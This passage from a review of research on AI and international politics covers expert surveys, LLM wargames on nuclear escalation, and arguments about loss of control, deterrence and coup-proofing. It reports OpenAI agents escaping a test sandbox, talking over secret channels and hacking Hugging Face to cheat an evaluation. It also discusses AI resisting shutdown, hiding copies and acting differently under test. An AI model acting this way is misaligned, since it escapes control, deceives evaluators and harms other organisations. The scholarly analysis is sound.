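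Timing may also have affected the answers. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro 2026), Mariami Tkeshelashvili, one of the institute's directors, says that the survey opened just after the release of Claude Mythos and closed just before an incident in which an autonomous OpenAI agent broke into another company's systems. She also overstates one result, saying respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, when only a third of them expected it.

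The surveys are better evidence of what people believe, and beliefs matter because governments act on them. If experienced American officials expect AGI by about 2032, some of them will give advice on that basis, whether or not the date is right. But a survey of Americans cannot show whether Chinese leaders fear an American AGI, which matters just as much for the risk of war. People also don't always do what they say in a survey. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, which come a little closer to a real decision by giving participants a security or economic crisis to work through under a simulated National Security Advisor.

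### What other states would get

Most governments will never build a leading AI model, and the research gives them much less attention. Stokes's framework covers two countries, and Sytsma's model has two economies. Pavel and colleagues considered a separate outcome in which both superpowers gain at everyone else's expense, but included it in their American and Chinese victory scenarios. For a government in Nairobi or Brasília, that outcome could matter more than which superpower gained more. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, whose contributors include Raqda Sayidali, a researcher at the ILINA Program, starts from such countries' interests instead.

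A few smaller states have something the superpowers need. The United States does not control the supply of advanced chips by itself, so in RAND's coalition scenario it depends on allies such as Japan and South Korea to keep those chips from China. Those allies could ask for access to AGI in return. Taiwan makes many of the most advanced chips, but this gives China another reason to want the island. Hosting data centres carries risks too. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates during its conflict with the United States.

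Countries without such assets may have to choose a supplier. In Cold War 2, both superpowers try to lock other countries into their own AGI, and in the New '90s, Washington decides who gets access. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that rapid progress in AI will frustrate countries' hopes of staying independent. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may be a cheaper way to avoid dependence. In CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), Vivek Chilukuri observes that Chinese open-weight models are becoming popular around the world as free alternatives to closed American systems. A government that has downloaded one can keep using it after a quarrel with Beijing, but it would still need chips to run the model and could not count on getting the next version.

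Using AI well may matter more to these countries than building it. According to CFR, the United States and China will not necessarily gain the most economically, because the gains also depend on a country's labour market, public finances and readiness for change. A rich country with a shrinking workforce might welcome machines that do office work, while a poorer country that earns foreign currency from call centres could lose that industry and have less money to help the people who lost their jobs. But *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report on an expert workshop, lists economic and military decline among the dangers for countries that adopt AI too slowly. A poor country could therefore be hurt both by automation abroad and by its own slow adoption of AI.

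Weisiger's argument has mixed implications for smaller armies. Well-supplied defenders who use advanced AI would become even harder to dislodge, and conquerors would still struggle to govern a hostile population. But he expects the gap between modern and unprepared armies to grow. Many poorer countries have unprepared armies, so the limits on what AGI could do in a war between great powers would do little to protect them.

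Smaller states could also pool their resources. More than 65% of the experts in CFR's survey thought a coalition of Global South countries that shared computing power would help spread frontier AI. CFR did not ask them whether the members could find the money, electricity and chips.

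## Experiments with language models in simulated international crises

Some researchers run wargames in which language models act as the governments of imaginary states in an invented crisis, and record the models' decisions. These experiments test behavior specific to general-purpose models, because an image-recognition program could not read a briefing, write to an ally and decide whether to invade.

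### Eight imaginary states

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base. GPT-4-Base is GPT-4 before the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. All five models are now obsolete, but later studies build on the experiment.

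In each game, one model played all eight states. The states had colours for names and profiles loosely based on real countries. Red, for example, saw Pink as a renegade province, much as China sees Taiwan. A game lasted 14 turns, each representing a day:

1. A program sent each state a briefing on the other states, recent events and changes in things like military capacity and trade.
2. The model wrote some private reasoning, then chose up to three actions from a list of 27, which ran from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. It could also send messages.
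3. The program adjusted each state's military capacity, trade and so on by fixed amounts for each action.
4. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 summarised the consequences for the next day's briefing.

Rivera and colleagues ran 150 games, ten with each model from each of three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. Every model escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over a game. Military capacity rose throughout, even though the states could disarm. GPT-4-Base used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions, and its explanation for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in at most about 0.2% of their actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did.

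Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4-Base is a poor guide to the products people use, but they included it partly because people can quite easily remove a model's safety training.

### Turning a game into a score

The escalation score gives each action points: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for waiting or sending a message, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. The researchers add up each state's points for the day and average the totals across the eight states.

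Suppose Red builds up its army (4), publicly criticises Blue (12) and negotiates a trade agreement with Yellow (−2), for a total of 14. Blue forms an alliance with Pink (4), shares intelligence (4) and restricts trade with Red (12), for a total of 20. The other six states each build up their armies and make two friendly visits, so each scores zero. The day's score is (14 + 20) ÷ 8, or 4.25. If Red launched a full nuclear attack instead of criticising Blue, the score would be 10.25.

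If all eight states build up their armies, form an alliance and share intelligence, the score is 12. That is higher than on the day of the nuclear attack, although no state has attacked or even criticised another.

In the neutral games run by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-4 had a higher average escalation score than Llama-2-Chat (9.78 against 4.44), even though GPT-4 took no violent actions and Llama-2-Chat occasionally used nuclear weapons. GPT-4's score was partly due to the number of actions it took, which was roughly three times as many. The scores are therefore best read alongside the paper's separate counts of violent and nuclear actions. One of the paper's headline figures, a 256% increase in GPT-3.5's score in the neutral games, is also wrong. The score rose from 10.15 to 26.02, an increase of about 156%.

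### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. The states resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, with more warheads on one side and a much larger army on the other.

The two models moved at the same time. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions formed a ladder from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities, with hidden values from −95 to 1,000. The side whose action was higher on the ladder gained territory. Actions at the nuclear level had a 5–15% chance of an accident that pushed them one to three rungs higher, and only the side that had the accident was told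 about it.

One turn in a game about the survival of a regime shows how these rules work together. GPT-5.2 had built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns, and Gemini forecast that it would use only conventional forces. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, "strictly limited to military targets". A simulated accident then moved its action three rungs up the escalation ladder, to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

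Claude won eight of its 12 games against the other models, GPT-5.2 won six and Gemini four. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of eight with one. Full nuclear war occurred three times, twice by accident and once because Gemini chose it. After one side took an action at the nuclear level, the other de-escalated 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when losing badly.

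Payne also reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. This figure counts every action with a value of 450 or more, including two that are threats to attack rather than attacks, so the share of games with an actual strike may be lower. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), an announcement from Payne's university, King's College London, describes the 95% as threats.

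### How rules and deadlines affect play

The rules of Payne's game reward escalation. A player that concedes while its opponent presses on loses territory, and a player that loses enough territory loses the game. Players also gain less territory from the most serious nuclear threats until someone has used a nuclear weapon. The models saw the results of each turn but not the numbers behind these rules. Their refusal to concede is still striking, but it is weaker evidence of a general tendency than it would be in a game where players could benefit from compromise.

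The briefings also encourage escalation. Gemini came close to following instructions when it chose full nuclear war in a scenario whose briefing warned players, "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction." But the wording alone did not determine the outcome. In another game, Claude received a similar warning, doubted the intelligence behind it, began by pulling its forces back and eventually won.

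Payne also finds support for theories of preventive war, because models in every game about a rising power reasoned that they should act before their chance disappeared. But Claude explained one such move by noting that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again", and reasoning that repeats the briefing is not independent evidence for a theory. Models are also trained on books and articles about strategy, so their reasoning may match a theory because the theory was in their training data.

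The effect of deadlines is harder to judge because the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without. Several had higher stakes, so GPT-5.2 may have been reacting to the stakes. Payne acknowledges the problem but thinks the deadline mattered more, since the models' behaviour was fairly consistent across scenarios. GPT-5.2 also showed restraint in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario that had no enforced deadline, which gives his view some further support. Running every scenario with and without a deadline would separate the two effects.

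### Small changes in wording

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) removed most of these complications by fixing the first nine rounds of a game and asking models for only the last move. The model advises a nuclear power whose opponent cannot retaliate, and launching always wins. Touchent tested nine models in three situations and four languages, 30 times each.

Five models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language. This mainly shows that they play to win when a prompt describes a game and tells them to win. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched less readily. When its side was already far ahead, it launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Touchent then added one sentence to the English prompt telling the model to do all its reasoning in English, and the launch rate rose to 93%, although the crisis was unchanged. When the added sentence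 told it to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims, which is a plausible but untested explanation.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested such effects on a much larger scale in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios written by experts, varying which country the model advised and repeating every question five times. In questions about escalation, models chose a nuclear threat or strike 8–23% of the time, depending on the model, and an actual strike less than 2% of the time. Averaged across models, the rate of threats and strikes combined was 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike had less effect,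 adding about eight percentage points at most.

The answers also varied between runs. Models gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A government that asked a question only once would not see this variation.

The answer options also affected the results. Two models refused to cooperate on arms control about 70% of the time. But when Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of these questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and each time they proposed cooperation with conditions. Some of the apparent opposition to arms control may therefore come from offering only yes or no.

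| Experiment | Models | Size | What a model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 5 | 150 games | Actions for eight states over 14 turns |
| Payne | 3 | 21 games | Announcements and actions for one of two states, for up to 40 turns |
| Touchent | 9 | 3,240 runs in the main test | The last move of a game |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 | 380,560 answers | One multiple-choice question at a time |

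GPT-5.2 took part in the last three experiments. It launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs, never deliberately chose full nuclear war in Payne's games, and recommended a nuclear strike in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions. It is hard to tell from these results whether GPT-5.2 is cautious.

The number of choices in each game explains part of the difference. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing on each turn. If each of those 32 choices had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 48% of games would include at least one strike (1 − 0.98³²). A model that rarely recommends a strike could therefore still use nuclear weapons in many long games. The rate in Payne's games was 95%, about twice as high, and the rules and briefings probably account for some of the remaining difference.

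### Comparisons with people

None of these four experiments had human players, so they cannot show that models are more warlike than people. Rivera and colleagues say that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious, but those people played different games.

In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues directly compared language models with national security experts in a wargame about the United States and China with no nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues, Lamparth's team found that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and that they shifted when the scenario changed. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares the moves of eight models in a game about Greenland with how governments behaved in territorial disputes involving superpowers from 1945 to 2015.

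Judging play in a wargame against history sets a demanding standard, because real leaders could die in a war they start, while players, human or machine, risk nothing. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also points out that the historical record covers only 80 years, so people's reluctance to use nuclear weapons may be weaker than it looks. It would be fairer to compare the models with experts playing his game under the same rules. Jensen and colleagues also want to collect experts' answers to their own questions, though they expect the experts to disagree.

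### From a game to a government

Governments are more likely to use models as advisers than to put them in command. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. An adviser's influence depends on who asks the question, who checks the answer and whether anyone disagrees. Experiments that don't simulate the government using the model omit these factors, as well as the wider institutions that Whyte, Cuomo and Jensen urged scholars to study in Baele and Bukhari's forum.

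Rivera and colleagues reply that officials may come to rely on a model so heavily that they approve its advice with little thought, so the model's tendencies would matter even with a person formally in charge. They add that armed forces would also give a model goals and historical background, as the experiment did. Both are good reasons to test models before using them, but neither shows how often officials would follow bad advice. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) also raises the problem that a model may answer differently in a test than in actual use.

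Payne defends simulations as a way to help people think about crises, as the stylised examples of Cold War strategists did. He says researchers must first establish where models do and do not reason like people, and that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. He answers the objection that his Cold War setting steered the models by pointing out that they behaved very differently from one another in the same setting. This shows that the setting did not determine everything, though it could still have made all three models more aggressive.

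He relies heavily on the reasoning that the models had to write before choosing an action. But that reasoning may not have caused the choice, and Rivera and colleagues warn that a model's stated reason is probably a poor guide to why it acted.

Some researchers have narrower aims. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses models to explore ideas from IR theory and does not claim that they behave like leaders or states. In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe (2026) evaluates an AI system as the opponent in a wargame about a NATO crisis in the Arctic. The system has to be realistic enough to give the human side useful practice.

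The experiments provide very little evidence about how AGI would change the balance of power. The models play leaders, but the researchers decide how strong each state is and how much each action changes its strength. No state in Payne's games can use AI to find submarines, speed up research or make its factories more productive. A researcher could add such powers to a game, but would have to decide in advance how much AGI improves an army or an economy, which is the main thing scholars of AGI disagree about.

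## AI systems, companies and armed groups as actors

In most research on narrow AI, the actors are states that own the tools, use them against one another and stay in control of them. In the wargames with language models, too, AI systems stood in for governments. This focus on states is already too simple, since drug cartels fly armed drones and private companies build the leading models. General AI would make it even less accurate, because an AI system might pursue aims that no government gave it.

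### The third risk of a race

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers. China might win. The race might cause a war, perhaps a nuclear one, by encouraging governments to automate decisions and leaving them unsure who was stronger. Finally, the winner might lose control of the system it had built. IR scholars know the first two dangers from earlier arms races, but the third is different because earlier weapons could not form plans against their owners.

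Loss of control could begin in training. Developers reward an AI for behaving as they want, but many goals can produce the same behaviour, so the system may act differently once it is in use. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference. A system with the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to gather power and resist shutdown, even if it was not conscious and had no ill will toward people. This reasoning resembles neorealism, the international relations theory that states seek power and security whatever else they want. Governments might not unite against such a system. Rendall and colleagues cite Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send its code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world.

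A race would leave less time for safety research and make safety depend more on the least careful competitor. If ten projects each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance of at least one making that mistake would be about 40%.

Leaving out loss of control can reverse the advice a government gets. In a simple example, two states are building superintelligence, and each can be careful or hurry. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one hurries, it has a 70% chance. The state that finishes second loses 50 points. Adding loss of control to the example introduces a further risk, with a 5% chance if the winner was careful and 20% if it hurried. If control is lost, both states lose 100 points, whichever one built the system.

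| This state | Its rival | Expected result, ignoring loss of control | Expected result, including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | −25 | −28.75 |
| Hurries | Careful | −15 | −29.75 |
| Careful | Hurries | −35 | −43.5 |
| Hurries | Hurries | −25 | −40 |

If the government ignores loss of control, it should hurry whatever its rival does. If it takes that danger into account, it should be careful as long as it expects its rival to be careful, which is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described. But if hurrying brings only a 10% chance of losing control, each state again does better by hurrying, and both end up with a payoff of −32.5, worse than if both had been careful.

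Some writers think the danger is a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and spend the time on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before that moment, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in using a lead that way. They also think China does not yet appear to be racing, and that American talk of a race could provoke one.

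They put most hope in safety research, which governments could do together or share. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because these devices do not make a warhead more powerful, while a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably could also make it a better military tool. American officials might therefore hesitate to share such a method.

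### How likely is a takeover?

Rendall and colleagues argue that the danger from power-seeking AI is large enough to deserve attention even if it is improbable. They quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated testing environment, communicated over secret channels, and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on an evaluation. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) treats such incidents as serious but doubts that they are early steps towards AI overthrowing governments by force. Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the incident, describes how they could lead to that outcome. Agents might take over more and more of an AI company's work until they controlled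 its operations and the development of later models. By then, governments and armies might depend on those models.

Their disagreement is partly about how much armies will hand over to AI, which IR scholars know something about. If Horowitz is right that armed forces are slow to reorganise around new technology, they should also be slow to become dependent on it, though a war could quickly change that. Steckler would rather focus on poorly controlled military AI than on a takeover, because many of the same remedies would help against both and officials would take the argument about military AI more seriously.

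Lindsay compares fear of AGI to religious belief in the end of the world, and regulation to the force that holds the end back. The comparison may help explain why the idea attracts people, but it is not evidence about whether a very capable system would obey its developers.

In September 2026, people were circulating estimates from well-known figures in AI that the technology had a 10–25% chance of destroying humanity. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, pointed out that there are no past cases from which to calculate such odds, so they express only personal confidence. The percentages in the table above have the same limitation. They show how the argument works, and the true chance of losing control could be far higher or lower.

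### Bargaining with an AI system

People and AI systems with conflicting goals would not have to fight. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, asks whether they could reach a settlement, as states in conflict usually do. Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining model to AI systems that can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as people. The model does not suit a vastly stronger system, which would have no need to bargain.

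Goldstein expects one cause of war, information failures, to be unusually strong. AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war before, and the two sides may interpret the same evidence differently. Suppose they are dividing something worth 100, and war would cost each side 5. If both think they have a 60% chance of winning, each will demand at least 55, and no division can satisfy both. If both correctly put their chances at 50%, each will accept 45, which leaves 10 to share.

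Goldstein also expects power to shift from people to AI systems. AI systems become more capable with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they might improve themselves. People could then have the same reason as a declining state to attack early. But a declining state usually can't stop its rival's economy from growing, while people can decide not to train a more powerful model. Goldstein therefore proposes a cap on AI capabilities. Every government would have to respect it, which is difficult if they are racing one another to build more capable AI.

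The remaining cause is a lack of focal points, which are obvious limits that each side expects the other to respect. Enemies may tacitly agree to spare cities or to keep the fighting inside certain borders. An AI system may have no cities, civilians or territory, so a rule against bombing cities would protect only people.

Goldstein's proposals include giving AI systems territory or letting them take part in democratic politics, perhaps through citizenship or a state of their own. These ideas depend on AI systems staying about as powerful as humans for long enough to make an agreement worthwhile. A system that soon became far stronger could ignore the agreement and use its territory as a base. Governments might also bargain separately with AI systems. A state losing a war could protect a system in exchange for better weapons, even if every other state wanted to shut it down.

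### Can anyone deter an AI system?

Gunitsky doubts that eighty years of thinking about nuclear weapons can help with AI. Deterrence requires the ability to hurt an opponent. The political scientist John Herz wrote in 1957 that a "hard shell" had once protected states, but that air power and nuclear weapons had pierced it. Gunitsky describes each country as now putting itself up as collateral and behaving because it could lose everything. A misaligned AI system has no population or industry for an opponent to threaten.

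Gunitsky argues that threatening to switch off an AI system deters it only if it expects the punishment and values its own survival. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident do not seem to have expected punishment, and it is unclear whether a system that can copy itself to another server would care about losing one copy.

This answer is hard to reconcile with Rendall and colleagues' argument. They expect a dangerous AI to resist shutdown because shutdown would stop it from reaching its goals, so it has something to lose. A system indifferent to shutdown is harder to threaten, but it also has less reason to resist being shut down. The worst case is therefore a system that cares about its goals and has hidden enough copies to be confident that one will survive. Preventing secret copies might do more for deterrence than making the threat more severe.

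### Where the comparison with armies breaks down

Gunitsky finds a better match in the study of civil–military relations. A government needs an army strong enough to defend the country, but such an army is also strong enough to overthrow the government. AI developers have a similar problem, because the abilities that make a system useful also make its disobedience dangerous. Peter Feaver, a scholar in that field, argues that military obedience depends on whether officers expect their civilian superiors to notice shirking and to punish it.

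Dictators who fear their generals often weaken their armies on purpose. They promote loyal officers over capable ones, divide the command and restrict communication between units. Political scientists call this coup-proofing. Gunitsky sees sandboxes and other safety measures as the AI equivalent, since they work by limiting what a system can do.

If Gunitsky is right that AI is hard to deter, the comparison fails for punishment, which is half of Feaver's explanation for obedience. Developers can retrain a disobedient model, an option governments don't have with a disobedient general. But developers would have to know that the retraining had changed the model's goals and not just its behaviour during tests.

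Dividing command among AI systems may protect less well against a coup than dividing it among people. A coup needs many people, and some of them may refuse or reveal the plot. If five commanders each have an independent 10% chance of joining, the chance that all five join is one in 100,000. If five copies of one model run those commands and share the same fault, the chance that all five join could be close to 10%. Torges (2026) warns in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that replacing soldiers with AI could allow a single hack, plotter or misaligned system to subvert a decisive part of a force. Torges recommends limiting how much of the force any one part of the command system can reach and avoiding weaknesses that all the parts share. Using several different models would help, provided training had not given them all the same faults.

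The incentives also differ. A dictator who weakens the army gets the main benefit himself, because he stays in power. An AI company or government that accepts a weaker model bears the full loss of business or military strength but shares the benefit with the whole world. So even leaders who understand the danger may do less AI coup-proofing than everyone would want.

Perfectly obedient AI systems would also be dangerous, because they would carry out illegal orders that soldiers can refuse. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky 2026) describes an article Gunitsky wrote with Bruce Schneier on how AI might help autocrats watch their officials more closely or replace them. A ruler would then have less need to choose between loyal subordinates and competent ones. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) worry that leaders anywhere could make an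 AI workforce loyal to themselves alone. They consider this risk about as important as a takeover by AI, and much more neglected.

Torges therefore wants checks on orders from the top, such as requiring several people to approve the use of force or having systems refuse clearly illegal commands. Commanders have good reason to support protection against hackers and misaligned AI, since it keeps them in control, but they often resist checks on their own orders.

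### Nathan Sears and existential security

Gunitsky's essay draws on the work of Nathan Sears, whose *Existential Security* (2020) proposed a framework for dangers of human origin that could destroy civilisation or cause human extinction. National security protects states and human security protects individuals, while existential security would protect humankind as a whole. Sears thought that treating such dangers as matters of national security could make them worse. In a race to superintelligence, for example, each state might speed up to protect itself and so increase the danger to everyone, including itself.

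Gunitsky explains that Sears used the term "survival interdependence" for a condition in which each state's survival increasingly depends on what other states do. For example, safe American laboratories would not protect Americans from a superintelligence that escaped in China. A state therefore has to fear its rival's mistakes as well as the deliberate actions it would fear in a security dilemma.

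Sears also wanted to change how scholars identify great powers. According to the memorial essay *Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023), he would ask who can destroy the world, and his answer was the United States, Russia and China. He also asked why the great powers had treated some dangers as existential, such as the spread of nuclear weapons, but not others, including AI. Belfield would have challenged some of his cases. For example, Sears counted agreement on biological weapons as a success, but the Soviet Union went on to build the largest biological weapons programme ever. By early 2023, Sears was planning a paper on superintelligence and great-power politics.

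Sears saw a use for securitisation, the appeal to grave threats that Burton distrusts. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) welcomed Sears's work but worried about who would speak for humanity. They feared that a few powerful states could use the language of human survival to pursue their own interests, or to justify surveillance far beyond what voters would normally accept. Their objection matters for AI because some proposals would concentrate advanced research in one international project. Such a project might prevent a race, but whoever ran it would hold the power that everyone else had given up.

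### AI companies as holders of power

By Sears's test, an AI company would be a great power if it had a superintelligence capable of destroying the world and could use it without a government's permission. No company is in that position, but the largest already have some kinds of power that IR scholars usually associate with states.

Companies' advantage over governments is easiest to measure in money. Segal reports that the US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The comparison excludes military research, but the gap is still very large. The companies also understand their models better than regulators do, so a breakthrough could catch a government unprepared.

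Segal suggests that companies might also pressure a weaker state by cutting off its access to models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or content rules. If the country's hospitals and ministries relied on one supplier, this could feel much like economic sanctions, though imposed by a company rather than a foreign government. The threat would be weaker if the country could switch to another company or run an open-weight model.

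The best test so far was a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, apparently to punish it, according to Segal. US forces were using the company's Claude model in operations in Iran at the time. Anthropic could openly disagree with its own country's military over a product the military relied on, but the government could respond with a measure that no company can use against a state.

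AI companies also have plenty of what Gunitsky calls collateral. Their data centres need land and electricity, their staff live under national laws, and courts can freeze their money. This should make companies much easier to deter than a misaligned AI system. It also makes them depend on the states that host them, so a strong company may add to American power in one dispute and limit it in another. Most measures of the AI balance count the leading models by country, which doesn't distinguish between these cases.

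Superintelligence could end this dependence. Segal writes that a laboratory that developed it could launch cyberattacks or create new weapons to seize power. The laboratory would have to develop superintelligence without its government noticing or stepping in, and then keep control of it.

### Wars outside the great powers

Armed groups and smaller states have received less attention than AI companies. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, August 2026) examines civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that are not between great powers. It tests the assumption that such conflicts matter much less than great-power wars as a source of AI-related catastrophe. The alternative it considers is that the two are within a factor of ten of each other in importance.

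They divide the question into three hypotheses, each about what smaller wars would increase:

| Hypothesis | How it could happen | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of a great-power war | Proxy wars escalate, distrust grows, or battlefields become testing grounds for AI | Likely |
| The harm from catastrophic terrorism | Groups learn skills in war zones, or AI helps them plan and coordinate attacks | Likely or probable |
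| The harm from loss of control over AI | Armies deploy unsafe systems in a hurry, or weak states let AI replace officials | Possible, but speculative |

For each hypothesis, Kempkey and colleagues drew a chain of causes, then used published research and historical cases to judge whether smaller wars would strengthen each link. For the first two hypotheses, they also wrote the chain as a multiplication. One of their formulas for great-power war multiplies the rate of smaller wars, the rate at which great powers become involved, the rate at which the conflict escalates, and the chance that efforts to calm it fail.

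Because the factors are multiplied, small increases compound. If AI raised each of the last three factors by a tenth, the danger would grow by about a third (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.33). If it raised each by half, the danger would more than triple. Kempkey and colleagues state that they judge only whether a factor will rise, and they do not estimate the danger from direct great-power conflict. They conclude that, for war and terrorism, the evidence gives the usual assumption little support, but testing a claim about a tenfold change requires estimating how much each factor would change as well as in which direction. Their work shows that the assumption has not been properly tested.

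No proxy war during the Cold War turned into a great-power war. Kempkey and colleagues credit careful crisis management, which sometimes barely succeeded and relied on leaders having hours to decide. AI-driven weapons could leave less time. But the same record also suggests that great powers try hard to avoid fighting each other directly, and AI might help them check facts in a crisis.

Kempkey and colleagues' most concrete evidence is on drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. Investigators later looked into reports that cartel-linked fighters had joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn drone skills, but the attacks had multiplied well before those reports. Kempkey and colleagues note that human skill has spread so far, not knowledge of AI. The case therefore shows how quickly an armed group can adopt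 a cheap weapon, but it does not show that such a group could use an advanced AI system to plan a catastrophe.

The hypothesis about loss of control connects smaller wars to Rendall and colleagues' third risk. A government that is losing a civil war may accept an unreliable AI system because waiting for a safer one could mean defeat. If it has also lost many of its officials, it may let the system gather intelligence, coordinate forces and make decisions, with few people left to notice a fault. None of this can happen until weaker states and armed groups get sufficiently capable AI, and Kempkey and colleagues do not try to predict when they will. Open-weight models are one obvious way for them to get it.

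## How future studies could be designed

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect great powers to sabotage a rival that races for superintelligence. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash say they think a war to stop a rival's AGI is unlikely. Both claims could be true, since the first covers any kind of sabotage and the second covers only war, and no event so far contradicts either.

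The table compares ten works on AI and international politics. Few of them state what evidence would change their conclusions, so the tests in the last column are inferred from their arguments.

| Work | AI system | Actors | Mechanism | Evidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz, 2018 | Narrow | Armed forces | Militaries that reorganise around AI gain most | Past military innovations | Militaries that barely reorganise gain as much |
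| Kreps | AGI in 15–30 years | United States, China | Uncertainty before AGI causes miscalculation | Early Cold War | Crises multiply as governments learn more about rivals' AI |
| Brundage | AI that does most computer work by 2027 | Companies, states | Competitors cut corners | Companies' conduct | Developers test as carefully with a rival close behind |
| Fearon | Language models to superintelligence | Nuclear powers | Countermeasures preserve retaliation | Theory, nuclear history | One state can reliably find all of another's weapons |
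| Hendrycks and colleagues | Superintelligence | Great powers | Fear of domination leads to sabotage | Nuclear analogy | Rivals able to sabotage an open bid for superintelligence leave it alone |
| Weisiger | AGI | Armies | Enemies adapt, which limits the advantage | Past and current wars | An army with AGI keeps winning after its enemy has had time to adapt |
| CNAS | AGI, imminent or existing | United States, China | States must turn AGI into power by using it | History, informed speculation | A state dominates others without using AGI widely |
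| Payne, 2026 | Three language models | Models playing leaders | Models escalate under pressure | 21 games | The same models compromise when the rules reward it |
| Rendall and colleagues | AGI, superintelligence | States, AI systems | Racing makes loss of control likelier | Theory, surveys, recent incidents | Developers under most pressure lose control no more often |
| Kempkey and colleagues | Increasingly capable AI | Smaller states, armed groups | Smaller wars spread and draw in great powers | Research, historical cases | Smaller wars add less than a tenth as much danger as great-power wars |

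Most of these authors write about a contest between two states or two armies. This is a simplification even for AGI projects, since a 2020 study cited by Rendall and colleagues found 72 of them in 37 countries. Many also write as if a country either has AGI or lacks it, though CNAS acknowledges that its arrival may be gradual and invisible to outsiders. Only Brundage and Payne rely mainly on evidence about general-purpose models.

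The authors differ most over whether having advanced AI is enough to make a state powerful. Researchers could test Brundage's and Payne's claims now, but Fearon's depends on AI that does not exist, so for claims like his they have to test the underlying assumptions instead.

### Replacing "AGI" with a list of capabilities

In October 2025, scholars and officials at a Perry World House conference discussed what research should come next. Henry and Shattuck (2025), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*, report complaints that definitions of AGI are vague and that the criteria for achieving it keep changing. Participants wanted researchers to study particular applications instead of "AI" in general.

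Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, proposes splitting the term "AGI" into commercial "low-AGI" and the "high-AGI" that states build for defence and intelligence. This could help a study of who governs AI, but it sorts systems by who makes them and for what purpose, and the same model can serve both commercial and state purposes, as Claude has.

A list of capabilities would be more useful for studying power. For example, a study could assume an AI system that can:

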